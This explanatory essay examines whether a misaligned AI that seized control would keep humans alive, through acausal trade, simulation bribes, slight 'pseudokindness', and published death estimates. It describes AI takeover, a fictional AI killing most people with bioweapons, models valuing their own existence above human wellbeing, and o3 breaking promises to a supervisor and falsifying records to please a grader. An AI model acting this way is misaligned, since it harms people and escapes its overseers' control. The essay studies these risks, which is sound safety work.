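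Whether an AI would take part depends on how it makes decisions. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its actions cause. If such an AI were sure its world was real, it would refuse, since nothing it did now could cause distant strangers to build cubes. It might still respond to the simulation scheme if it thought it might be in one of the simulations. Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it was in. This AI could accept an acausal trade even if it knew it was real, provided the other side's predictions were good enough. Matolcsi would run the simulations anyway, because they require few resources beyond the payment and the first AI to take over may not be an ideal reasoner. Greenblatt doubts that this helps much, because an AI so easily swayed by simulations might soon lose everything to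 others who exploited the same weakness.

*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* requires even less contact, because no one has to predict or simulate a particular partner or check that others have cooperated. In a big enough universe, many agents probably reason much as you do, so your choice is evidence about theirs, and you act as you hope they will. An AI might leave its humans alive because many distant agents care about people like them, and because doing so is evidence that those agents are giving some weight to cubes.

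In a simple model, each agent can give up one unit of resources to help the others' goals, dividing the help evenly among them. The help is worth *k* times as much to those who receive it as to the giver. If the AI's decision to help raises by *r* the chance that each of the others helps, the AI expects to gain *rk* units for the one it gives up. If *k* is ten, *r* must be above one in ten for the AI to gain more than it gives up. The number of agents cancels out, so a larger universe doesn't make up for a weak link between their decisions. It's far from obvious that an AI that has just taken over a planet makes decisions in a way similar enough to that of agents that care about humans.

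### How many branches succeed

Soares argued against most hopes of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). He rejected a plan to get half the universe from an AI and use part of that half to simulate and reward it, because the AI would end up with less than if it had kept everything. Matolcsi agrees, but in his proposal the reward comes from worlds where the AI never took over, and it is larger than what he asks the AI to give up.

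Soares's objection to this version is that there may be almost nobody to make the payment. He thinks of the payers as living in other branches of history. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits as chance events turn out in different ways, and some branches have much more weight than others. If humanity's success required 75 even-odds quantum events to all go the right way, the successful branches have a weight of one in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². Even with 100 billion stars each, the 20 billion galaxies within reach hold only about one-twentieth of 4 × 10²² stars, so the survivors could give up everything they had and still be unable to buy one star for each lost world.

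This problem remains even if humanity seems to have, say, a 20% chance of success. Soares replies that such a chance doesn't mean 20% of branches succeed. If an engineer gives a new bridge a 20% chance of being strong enough, it will probably hold every lorry or none, rather than one in five. Likewise, aligning an AI may be either easy enough that humanity succeeds in nearly every branch, or so hard that it succeeds in almost none.

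Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought the figure of 2⁷⁵ was hard to reconcile with Soares's own career. Which people are born depends on tiny chance events at conception. Greenblatt supposed that if Soares had never existed, the risk of takeover would be higher by one in 10 billion. In that case, a little randomness a few decades ago changed the odds by at least that much, which is vastly more than one in 2⁷⁵. Matolcsi said that if nobody could change the odds by more than one in 2⁷⁵, Soares would do better to work on malaria.

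Soares answered that 2⁷⁵ was the point at which survivors could no longer afford a star, not his estimate of how doomed people are. He thought 75 events would very likely be enough to save humanity starting from 50 years ago. His best guess was that they wouldn't be enough starting from the present, but he hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument.

The reply about his career seems sound, but it leaves a lot of room for pessimism. Greenblatt noted that trade would be difficult if only one branch in 10 billion survived. A month's delay loses each AI 0.3 galaxies, so by the inequality, each survivor would have to pay 3 billion galaxies, or 15% of everything within reach, to make up for the delay in every lost world. If one branch in a million survived, the payment would be 300,000 galaxies. At one in a hundred, it would be about 30 galaxies, a tiny part of what each survivor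 had.

Matolcsi thinks the payers could come from any civilization roughly similar to ours, including one whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago, and not only from branches that split off recently. Including civilizations that diverged earlier probably adds more survivors, but Soares points out that these survivors would also have more lost worlds to save and less reason to care about ours in particular. Matolcsi replies that only the ratio of survivors to lost worlds matters.

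### Whether the survivors would pay

Survivors could also decide that they had better uses for their planets. Soares guessed that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, partly because people can enjoy more when they are together. If so, humanity would be worse off giving up planets in universes where it survived to keep one in a universe where misaligned AI took over.

Matolcsi answers that many people would obviously make this trade, and that they could do so from their own share without anyone else's agreement. He is especially impatient with people who warn parents that AI will kill their children but wouldn't commit a billionth of the future's resources to preventing it. He accepts that swapping ten planets for one is a bad deal on a strictly utilitarian view, which counts only the total amount of good, but he wants the trade because he doesn't want his friends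 and their children to die.

That motive might not last. One commenter compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future wealth on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thought a better comparison was a child's solemn vow to spend one part in 100 million of that wealth on action figures, which he expected most adults to keep. Another commenter suggested that a young AI would put the chance of payment at 50% and still accept. At those odds, an offer of ten planets is worth five, so *p* would have to be above one in six instead of one in 11.

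People who care about those who died in lost worlds could also help them without paying an AI. A commenter described a friendly AI that simulates many possible worlds, finds people who are about to be killed, and copies them into its own world. Soares also thought that distant survivors might prefer this because they wouldn't have to pay an AI. A copy may be enough for someone who wants those particular minds to go on existing. But Matolcsi wants the original people to stay alive on the original Earth, and copying them elsewhere wouldn't achieve that. If most survivors preferred copying, an AI that understood this would have much less reason to spare anyone.

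### Too many AIs, and too many simulators

The survivors would also have to work out what the AI would want as payment. Some misaligned AIs might want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks, and Soares doubted that survivors could tell which kind had killed people in another branch. The simulation version avoids this problem because the simulators can see what the AI they are simulating wants and pay it in that. The real AI only has to believe that it would get whatever it wants if it were in a test.

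The acausal version needs a further argument because there may be far too many kinds of AI to pay them all. A commenter supposed that specifying an AI's goals takes 100 bits of information, which allows for about 10³⁰ kinds. Matolcsi replied that each successful civilization can choose one kind to pay at random, with probability proportional to how often that kind arises. A kind that takes over one in 10³⁰ of the lost worlds then gets one in 10³⁰ of the payments, so the ratio of payments to losses is the same for every kind.

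Other simulators might reward different behaviour. After taking over, a misaligned AI could run its own simulations and reward young AIs for ignoring their humans. Matolcsi thinks humans would outbid it, because some would gladly give up ten planets to save the Earth, while an AI that values planets linearly would lose by giving up ten to secure one. That seems right for most AIs, since few would have any special interest in the Earth. But a young AI that thought of many reasons why someone might simulate it, each calling for different behaviour, might stop guessing and do what it originally wanted.

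Some goals would be hard for decent people to reward. Matolcsi's example is an AI that loves hunting foxes. The simulators might offer it 30 planets instead of 10 if it agreed to hunt only robot foxes that can't feel anything. He accepts that there may be no acceptable deal with some AIs, and that such an AI would have no reason to spare humans.

### Whether the AI would listen in time

In his 2022 post, Soares argued that an AI would easily recognise reality, since reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people can run. Matolcsi agrees that an AI could rule out simulations run by present-day people, but he doesn't see how a young AI could rule out simulators who control galaxies, live under different laws of physics, and can interfere with its senses and even its reasoning. If it concluded that humans had never had a chance of success, it couldn't be sure the simulators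 hadn't planted that conclusion.

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, a later post with comments from April 2025, extends this idea to hypothetical simulators who remove the evidence of an outside world from mathematics and logic themselves, so that even a perfect calculation wouldn't reveal it. The post claims that Soares's objections don't apply to such simulations. But the deception would have to be complete. A real AI can check its mathematics in many independent ways, and if it thinks no simulator could make all the checks agree, it will conclude that it isn't being tested.

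An AI might also dismiss the idea without refuting it. Matolcsi lists this as one way his plan could fail, noting that some people are very shrewd in politics but would never take an argument about simulations seriously. Another commenter complained that such proposals start from human confusion about how to reason from one's own existence and assume an AI would share it.

Greenblatt raised a timing problem that seems more serious for living people. The AI has to make its largest sacrifices during the takeover and in the weeks after it, when its factories are about to make the planet uninhabitable. It may not yet be good at predicting distant civilizations, and if those civilizations know that their offers can't affect what it does at that stage, they have no reason to make any. The simulation scheme suits this stage better, since it only requires the AI to suspect that someone is watching.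 But neither scheme does much to protect people whose deaths would help the AI win. Matolcsi accepts that an AI would use nuclear weapons on a country if that improved its chance of taking over, because the universe is worth so much more to it than ten planets.

### Insurance among strangers

In the comments, Greenblatt developed a version in which civilizations insure one another before they know which of them will fail. For example, three planets might each have an independent 50% chance of an AI takeover. All three species agree that any species that keeps control will spend up to a thousandth of its resources to pay the other planets' AIs to spare people. If the AIs accept, a species dies out only when all three fail, so its risk of extinction falls from 50% to 12.5%.

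Soares thought that competent civilizations would decline to join, just as people wouldn't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour. Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, before starting to smoke, and that humanity is still in that position because it doesn't know how competent it will turn out to be. Soares also argued that the offer would fail once a civilization thought about it carefully, because one that is good at thinking would notice this about itself and look for better partners.

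They also disagreed about how correlated the failures would be. If alignment is too hard for any civilization like ours, everyone in the pool fails. By May 2025, another online post had raised the question of whether civilizations should deliberately randomise their actions if one survivor can rescue the rest. Greenblatt thought that even in the worst tenth of cases, more than one in 1,000 similar civilizations would keep control. If each of those spent a millionth of its resources, there would be about a billionth of a universe for each lost world. At Ord's rate, that would compensate an AI for a five-year delay. If the AIs demanded a thousand times what they lost because of the distance and the doubt about payment, the same amount would cover less than two days. That might be enough to preserve people's brains, but not to build shelters for everyone.

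### Where the argument ended

Matolcsi and Soares argued longest about whether survivors could direct their payments to worlds that had really been lost. Soares compared the problem to a gas that was once squeezed into the corner of a box. It's easy to make up a plausible current arrangement of the particles, but almost none of those arrangements would return to the corner if run backwards. Survivors could likewise imagine a huge number of lost civilizations that never existed, and would waste nearly all their payments on those civilizations' AIs. He thought this might well leave the survivors with practically no buying power.

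Matolcsi offered Soares a $100 bet, to be settled by judges they both trusted. While they were working out the terms, Soares changed his mind and called his earlier argument "straightforwardly incorrect". He now thought simulators could wait until real aliens within their territory were about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample. He also thought that even if the simulators mostly invented their worlds, an AI that couldn't tell an invented world from a real one should still accept the offer, because AIs as a whole would end up with more.

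Soares did not conclude that people would be safe. If the simulators are real aliens, he said, they have no need to hide. They could openly offer the AI one star for the people it had saved, and give those people a second star to live on. He already thought such a sale possible, but he expects the results of these sales to be strange more often than pleasant. Matolcsi still wants some invented simulations, to protect people whose AI discovers that there are no friendly aliens within its reach. Another commenter doubted Soares's concession, arguing that a good enough reasoner would notice that nearly all invented worlds differ from real ones. Soares agreed that a superintelligence might be hard to deceive, but thought it hardly mattered, because the AI could still sell people to aliens.

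Soares and Greenblatt also came closer to agreeing. Both thought distant civilizations were more likely to save people out of kindness than through an insurance scheme. As a wild guess, Greenblatt put the chance that the schemes would matter at 35% on his own view of the risks and 20% on Soares's, unless kindness alone had already achieved most of what the schemes could. A third commenter guessed that people had a 30% chance of surviving to a substantial extent through insurance if nothing that took fewer resources had saved them, and a 15% chance through something like evidential cooperation.

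Matolcsi had meanwhile weakened his promise. A commenter had warned him against strong commitments because acausal trade could be dangerous. Matolcsi agreed, citing the risk of blackmail, and no longer recommended a firm commitment to the scheme. He promised instead to remember how frightening it was not to know whether humanity would win, and to support something like his plan if nobody had found a serious reason against it.

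### What the payment buys

This is the only reason for an AI to keep people that comes with the payer's terms for how they should live. Matolcsi would pay ten planets if the AI left humans alone on Earth, reduced in proportion to the number it killed while taking over. He would pay two if it permanently left only some human population alive and free. He would also pay two if it killed everyone's bodies but ran their minds in a virtual world, provided his advisers were satisfied that the copies had experiences like those of the originals. He would pay nothing for a stored record that nobody ran. He would add another ten planets for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants didn't really object to.

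Matolcsi deliberately keeps the request simple, asking the AI to leave people alone but not to make anyone's life ideal. Soares had argued that even if an AI agreed to provide what people valued, they couldn't describe it precisely enough. Matolcsi thinks an AI could easily predict that the payers want it to leave people alone.

The difference between the two payments affects which form of preservation an AI would choose. Suppose the payers keep Matolcsi's ratio but offer a whole galaxy for living people and a fifth of a galaxy for running emulations. Sheltering everyone still loses the AI 0.3 galaxies, while preserving everyone's brains and running the minds later loses it about 0.02. An AI with *p* below 9% would preserve nobody. Between 9% and 26%, it would do best to let the bodies die and run the emulations. Above 26%, it would leave people alive on Earth.

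## Small preferences about humans left over from training

An AI that cared even slightly about people would keep them because it wanted to, even if it had no use for them, no buyer and no offer of payment from strangers. The term *wH* in the inequality *b* + *wH* > *c* represents this preference. Even a tiny weight *w* could be enough, since *c* is probably less than a billionth of what the AI could eventually have. A tiny preference in the other direction could be just as decisive, because an AI that slightly preferred a world without people would have little reason to spare them.

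Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued about this in the comments under one of Soares's posts. Christiano called the preference "kindness", by which he meant caring whether existing weak agents get what they want. He measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend on this. Soares thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations and replaced it with *pseudokindness*.

### Why an AI might care a little

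Christiano argues that many people care a little about whether actual cows get what they want. If people only liked how cows look, artificial cow-shaped objects designed to look nicer would suit them better. People do kill cows, but for something they value, such as meat, and Christiano thinks they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He considers it safe to say that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of weak agents.

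He understood Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. That would make them confident that AIs will be a million times less pseudokind than humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and he asked what could justify that confidence.

He also argues that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that one of them concerns people. If training leaves an AI with *k* small preferences, and each has an independent chance *q* of being pseudokind, the chance that at least one is pseudokind is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. If *q* is one in 1,000, ten preferences give a 1% chance, a thousand give 63%, and ten thousand make it nearly certain. But if the preferences aren't independent, because they all come from the same few features of training, having more of them adds little. Humans do play a large part in that training, since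 the AI learns from their writing and then from their judgments of its answers.

Neither evolution nor training would select strongly for or against a preference for spending a trillionth of one's resources on others, because so small an amount hardly affects how well a mind does. So Christiano thinks that whether a mind has such a preference depends on the quirks of how that kind of mind forms, which nobody can work out from first principles.

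One objection is that people single out kindness as a trait to expect elsewhere only because humans happen to be kind. Christiano thinks that would be a fair complaint about expecting AIs to enjoy art, since people ask about art only because they like it. But any species that builds a powerful AI, kind or not, has reason to ask whether the AI will spare it. Human kindness is therefore fair evidence, although it is only one case.

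Yudkowsky objected that human kindness came from a series of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship, mostly lived near their allies, and used empathy to predict one another. An AI's history would be quite different. Christiano replied that nobody has shown these accidents to be unusually favourable to kindness. If many separate factors each add a little, most species will have some of them, and the totals will vary less than if everything depended on one. AI training also has factors of its own, since the AI imitates text by people who are often kind, is under strong pressure to seem kind, and does better when it is kind to humans.

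Christiano found one argument against expecting AIs to be kind compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were not very intelligent, and if it had kept optimising people as they grew smarter, it might eventually have removed their kindness. Developers do keep training an AI as it grows smarter, but that would remove kindness only if being kind lowered the AI's scores.

A single example can't show that pseudokindness is common among possible minds. But given that example, near-certainty that AIs will have none is hard to defend, especially when the amount in question is so small.

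### Caring in the wrong way

In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that loading only some human values into an AI is different from loading all of them at a low weight. An AI with all of them at a low weight might use nearly everything for its own purposes, but it would use the small share it set aside for people as they would want. An AI with only some of them might devote far more resources to people and still give them a bad future. For instance, an AI with every human value except the liking for novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever, and devoting more resources to people would only give them more copies of that day.

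They doubt that an AI would pick up many stray preferences. Humans, they argue, adopt odd preferences easily. For example, their book has a parable about aliens who care how many stones are in a nest, and they think there is a decent chance that at least one reader will carry 41 stones indoors to prove a point. They suspect that this readiness is peculiar to humans and may come from peer pressure and a tribal past.

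Even if an AI acquired a preference for "free people getting what they want", its other preferences might distort that one. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they could, they would probably remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them first.

The phrase also has many readings. The AI might grant any wish within a fixed budget of energy and matter, with no safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might count all living things as people, almost equally, and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much people came to resent them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They expect the real outcome to fall short of even these, or to be stranger.

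Soares also denied that humans are pseudokind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the $5 could instead help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that people who met a young alien species would likewise teach it friendship instead of giving it what it asked for. A tiny budget doesn't protect anyone if the AI prefers to spend it on something slightly different.

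Christiano answered that people don't normally help this way. If they try to help some creatures and the creatures hate the proposal, they try something else. Some utilitarians might "help" humanity in a way that most humans would think as bad as murder, but he considers them unusual. Most people who wanted to help would ask the creatures, learn that they didn't want to die, and not kill them.

Soares worried that if the creatures' preferences weren't very consistent, they could agree to one attractive change after another and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. To prevent this, a helper would have to work out what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls their *coherent extrapolated volition*. Soares thought a typical AI was much less likely to care about this than about satisfying preferences in some sense. Christiano thought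 a helper could avoid killing everyone without going that far, because respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their autonomy.

One commenter asked why a helper worried about ruining the aliens wouldn't just leave them alone. Another, Vladimir Nesov, built his definition of pseudokindness on that idea. In his version, the AI would set aside some computing power, run the people and their surroundings as a closed system, and not interfere. This is simpler than working out what everyone would want on reflection. It would also leave people free to harm one another or build something dangerous inside their own world.

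The two sides were partly answering different questions. Soares's examples show how easily an AI could ruin people's lives while trying to please them, but in most of the examples the AI keeps people around, at least at first. Another commenter pointed out that almost any method of reading human preferences should detect the wish not to die, because it is so simple and widespread. By the end, Soares had moved somewhat towards thinking that a random misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred, though he hadn't settled on that view.

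### Whether the preference would survive reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, could imagine an AI of roughly human ability caring about the preferences of existing people, but he didn't expect that idea to survive once the AI was far more intelligent. Someone from a pre-modern society might be shocked that later people do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make crops grow. Later people stopped because they no longer divide up the world that way, not because they became cruel, and an AI might come to regard "what existing humans want" as a similar confusion. It might then care about an idealised human that no actual person resembled. Habryka's speculative example is an AI trained on text that ends up valuing minds that are even better than people at producing internet text.

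Christiano saw this as a claim about what long reflection does to any mind, including a human one. He didn't believe that humans who reflected for long enough would give up 99% of their concern for existing creatures. Even if they did, 1% of a millionth would still be ten times the billionth that might keep people alive. Ryan Greenblatt also found it implausible that humanity would choose on reflection to replace itself. He could imagine deciding that his own copies should be replaced by something better, though he said this was partly because he would accept such a decision now. He would probably still want to keep alive anyone who didn't want to die.

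An AI that can redesign itself could remove a preference without waiting for its concepts to change. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect it to discard a stray preference for human freedom once it starts to reflect and modify itself, though they don't say exactly why. An AI normally has a reason to protect its preferences, since one that wants people to be free can foresee that they will be less free if it stops wanting this. But an AI with thousands of conflicting impulses has to decide which are its goals and which are bad habits, and it could put a slight concern for people in either category.

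### The "race" ending of AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of the next few years in which an AI faces this decision. In one of its two endings, called "race", a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, an AI that the company OpenBrain suspects of working against it.

OpenBrain has tried to train Agent-4 to be helpful, honest and harmless, but long training on difficult tasks has distorted those aims. Things it first did as means to other goals, such as gaining knowledge or resources and impressing people, have become ends in themselves. Agent-4 has many conflicting drives and can't easily tell which are its real goals. It mostly postpones the question and builds a successor whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

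That successor, Agent-5, later makes a deal with a Chinese AI, and the two design Consensus-1, which inherits the distorted values of both. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds that humans are in the way of its factories and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". According to a footnote, this arguably means that only a few people died.

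In one ending of AI 2027, laboratories, data centres and particle colliders cover the Earth by 2035. Engineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" sit in office-like rooms all day, viewing readouts of the AI's work and excitedly approving of it, because this satisfies some of the drives of Agent-4, a misaligned AI. Brain scans and genomes of the Earth's former inhabitants are stored in a memory bank.

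The scenario is invented and doesn't make this outcome more likely, but it shows how a preference about people could persist without protecting any of them. An AI that learned to impress human reviewers might keep wanting something like a reviewer's approval. Actual humans criticise, get bored and sometimes try to switch the AI off, so they wouldn't be the best source of that approval. The same problem arises for an AI that loves symmetry, except that here the AI wants something nearly human.

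The scans have a different purpose. Agent-4 has put off deciding what it ultimately wants, so it has reason not to destroy information it might turn out to want. According to another footnote, if the Earth were special to Agent-4, the AIs could preserve it and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead. Sparing people would therefore not have been difficult, and everyone dies in this story because training produced no such preference.

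### What training has left in existing models

Researchers can't examine the goals of a superintelligence, but they can study the preferences of current models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of short descriptions from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answer A or B. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders.

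They then fitted a value to each outcome. In their model, an outcome *x* has an average value *μₓ* and a random variation *σₓ*, and the chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the values are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. The larger the difference relative to the variation, the more consistent the choice.

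The larger the language model, the better such values described its answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues also used the fitted values to calculate exchange rates, meaning how much of one good a model would give up for another, and applied them to human lives and to the wellbeing of the model GPT-4o. They report that some models valued their own existence above human wellbeing.

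These are answers to a questionnaire, and a model that has learned to play a helpful assistant might answer in that role without caring about any of the outcomes. If the answers do reflect what a model wants, then its preferences about people, for or against, are vastly stronger than Christiano's argument requires. A questionnaire couldn't detect preferences as weak as the ones he has in mind, so it can't show that an AI is strictly indifferent to anything. If the difference in value between two outcomes were a billionth of the random variation, the model would choose the better one 50.00000004% of the time, and researchers would need over a billion billion answers to notice.

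Models' behavior when they have a job to finish may be more informative. The approving creatures in *AI 2027* come from a drive to please whoever judges the AI's work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for something like this drive in a real system. It used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which an automated grader scored the model's answers and training strengthened whatever scored well. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

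A model trying to please the grader will behave like one trying to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

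| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A test in which the model could falsify records gave a similar result. The researchers also instilled beliefs about coding style, such as a preference for single or double quotation marks. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, averaged over 14 coding tests. The balance changed comparatively little when two of those other authorities conflicted, so o3 hadn't just become more responsive to authority in general.

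The study covers only one training run, and most of its tasks were short programming exercises. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The test cannot distinguish between models that pursue the grader's approval for its own sake and models that pursue it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to their goals.

The result weakens Christiano's suggestion that developers' pressure on AIs to seem kind might leave some real kindness behind. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a model can behave very well for reasons that have little to do with the people it deals with. A superintelligence that still wanted a high score could seize control of the scoring and would then have no need for humans. But a model driven to please graders could also care a little about people, and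 a test of which authority it obeys in a conflict wouldn't reveal that.

Animals offer a closer parallel to weak agents that an AI has little reason to please. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tested ten leading models as agents carrying out user requests, where some of the options harmed animals. Nine of the ten spared animals significantly less often than random choice would have. Claude Opus 4.8 spared them most often, at 64.7%, about the rate expected by chance, and GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 least often, at 19%. The test made the harmful option the closest match to the request, so the low scores mainly show that the models put the request first.

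You would expect this result when an agent has a slight preference and a strong one but can choose only one option. The models might still care enough about animals for that to decide between two equally suitable bookings. A travel agent can't book a billionth of a different holiday, but an AI in control of billions of galaxies could give most of them to its main goal and still spare one planet. The result is therefore better evidence of how an AI would treat people during a takeover, when sparing them might get in its way, than of what it would do once it had won.

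### Preferences that count against people

If training leaves an AI with many small preferences about people, some of them may be hostile. One commenter asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to protecting weak agents wouldn't also have a trillionth devoted to watching its enemies suffer, or to exercising power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. He was arguing only against the claim that it would be indifferent to them.

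He thinks training is much less likely than evolution to produce spite, because he can't see what an AI would gain from it during training. If an AI learned to make threats, it would probably use them as a means to something else. The commenter suggested that training could still produce spite if developers trained AIs in competition with one another, or tried to give an AI a sense of justice that also made it want to punish people. Yudkowsky and Soares note that when they supposed an AI might pick up a liking for human freedom, they assumed it would favour things people speak well of. Without that assumption, an AI that absorbed ideas from its training text would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven.

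An AI could also kill people because of a preference that isn't hostile to them. Another commenter pointed out that humanity spends far more on meat, milk and eggs than on animal rights, so most farm animals gain little from people's slight concern for them. In the notation used so far, *wH* becomes a sum with one term for each preference that involves humans, and the AI keeps people only if that sum plus *b* exceeds *c*. For example, a preference for human freedom with a weight of a trillionth would be outweighed by a preference for replacing humans with something more agreeable with a weight of a billionth.

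Some unpleasant preferences would also make human survival more likely. An AI that enjoyed power over people would need people, so it would be more likely to keep them, even though it would make their lives worse. The more preferences about humans an AI acquires in training, the less likely it is to be strictly indifferent to them and the more likely it is to preserve them in some form, but the people it preserves won't necessarily be better off.

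### Competition between AIs

A small preference might also disappear if many AIs were competing and building successors. One commenter argued that the AIs best at seizing resources would spread, and that any concern for humans would shrink a little with each generation. Such a concern would matter only if the first AIs had it and reached a stable agreement with one another before many generations had passed.

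Greenblatt replied that selection would act only on how AIs behave. An AI that cares mostly about long-run power will do whatever secures it and can satisfy its other wishes later. A simple calculation supports him. Humanity's current energy use would have to double about 110 times to match the output of every star within reach. If one AI gave a millionth of its growth to humans at every stage and its rival gave nothing, the first would end up less than a hundredth of a percent smaller.

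The situation would be different if the AI had to pause for a month to build shelters while an equal rival doubled in size. Greenblatt accepts that in an all-out race, an AI that devoted only a millionth or a billionth of its concern to humans might not be able to save anyone without falling too far behind. But he is fairly optimistic that AIs would reach an agreement before their industry boiled the oceans.

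Another commenter thought that even a lone AI would drop its concern for people, because taking them into account would complicate its calculations everywhere and use up computing power. That would matter if humans were scattered throughout its territory, but if they all lived on one planet or in one shelter, a small separate system could look after them, and the AI could ignore them when planning for the rest of the universe.

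Delay therefore threatens a small preference more than gradual selection does, and an AI can reduce the delay by choosing a different form of preservation. Christiano thinks that humans needn't die if the AI cares about them at the level of a billionth, but that at a trillionth it matters whether the AI keeps them alive or only stores their brain states. He notes that freezing people and reviving them later would take less kindness than keeping them alive. So an AI that cared slightly about people and had a rival close behind might preserve their brains in the first days, let their bodies die, and run their minds once it was secure, if it still wanted to.

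## Published estimates of how many people would survive

The most detailed estimate of how many people would survive a takeover is in Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about 50% of people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. The 50% is an average over very different outcomes, from almost no deaths to 8 billion. Every input is a guess, and Greenblatt called the notes low effort. When LessWrong's editors featured them, he wished there had been a better post to choose.

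### How Greenblatt gets to 50%

In Greenblatt's estimate, the largest source of deaths is the AI's industry making the Earth uninhabitable. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, because it cares slightly or because someone would give it something in return. He thinks there is a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for example because the AI is impatient or racing a rival. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough.

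He also sees a 30% chance of a much larger motive, above one part in 1,000. That would probably overcome those obstacles, so he cuts the 20% to 15%. After a small allowance for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He expects it to kill around 30% of people on average. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of this, other cases with a high death toll for 7, and cases with fewer deaths for about another 7.

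The AI might also want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that Greenblatt counts the change as killing them. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

AIs might kill people to win or keep power, and other AIs' failed attempts to take power could also kill people. Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction, the struggle for power would kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

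The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, close to his total of 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25% of humanity and brings expected deaths to about 50%. You can check this by multiplying the shares of people who survive each danger. Greenblatt doesn't say how many people an AI that wanted them dead would kill on average, but 7% fits his other figures. The share who die is then

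1 − (0.71 × 0.93 × 0.75) = 50%.

### The inputs that matter most

The table shows how changing one input at a time affects both results. The calculations treat the three dangers as independent and keep Greenblatt's ratio between cases where industrial growth kills everyone and cases where it kills a high fraction of people.

| Change to the inputs | Expected deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
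| None | 50% | 22% |
| Chance of a small motive is 50%, not 85% | 65% | 37% |
| Chance of a small motive is 15% | 80% | 52% |
| A small motive fails 30% of the time, not 15% | 57% | 29% |
| An AI is twice as likely to want people dead | 54% | 26% |
| The struggle for power is twice as deadly | 67% | 27% |
| The struggle for power kills nobody | 34% | 18% |

The chance of extinction depends mostly on whether the AI has any motive to preserve people. The expected number of deaths depends about equally on that motive and on how violent the takeover is, and none of the reasons for preserving people would do much to reduce the violence.

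Greenblatt became less confident about the motive in the comments beneath the Redwood Research notes. He put the chance that an AI would be kind enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people at 35%, though another of his comments put it at roughly 50%. He gave trade a 75% chance of supplying a motive, provided that the AI cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If kindness and trade were independent and both conditions were certain to hold, the chance of at least one motive would be 84%, almost exactly his original figure. If there were only a 50% chance that both conditions held, it would be 59%, and expected deaths would rise to about 61%. Greenblatt also agrees that the two motives are correlated, which lowers the chance of having at least one.

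He revised his own estimate by less, raising the chance that industrial growth kills most people to about 35%, which would bring expected deaths to around 56% if nothing else changed. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%, and said much of his change of view came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

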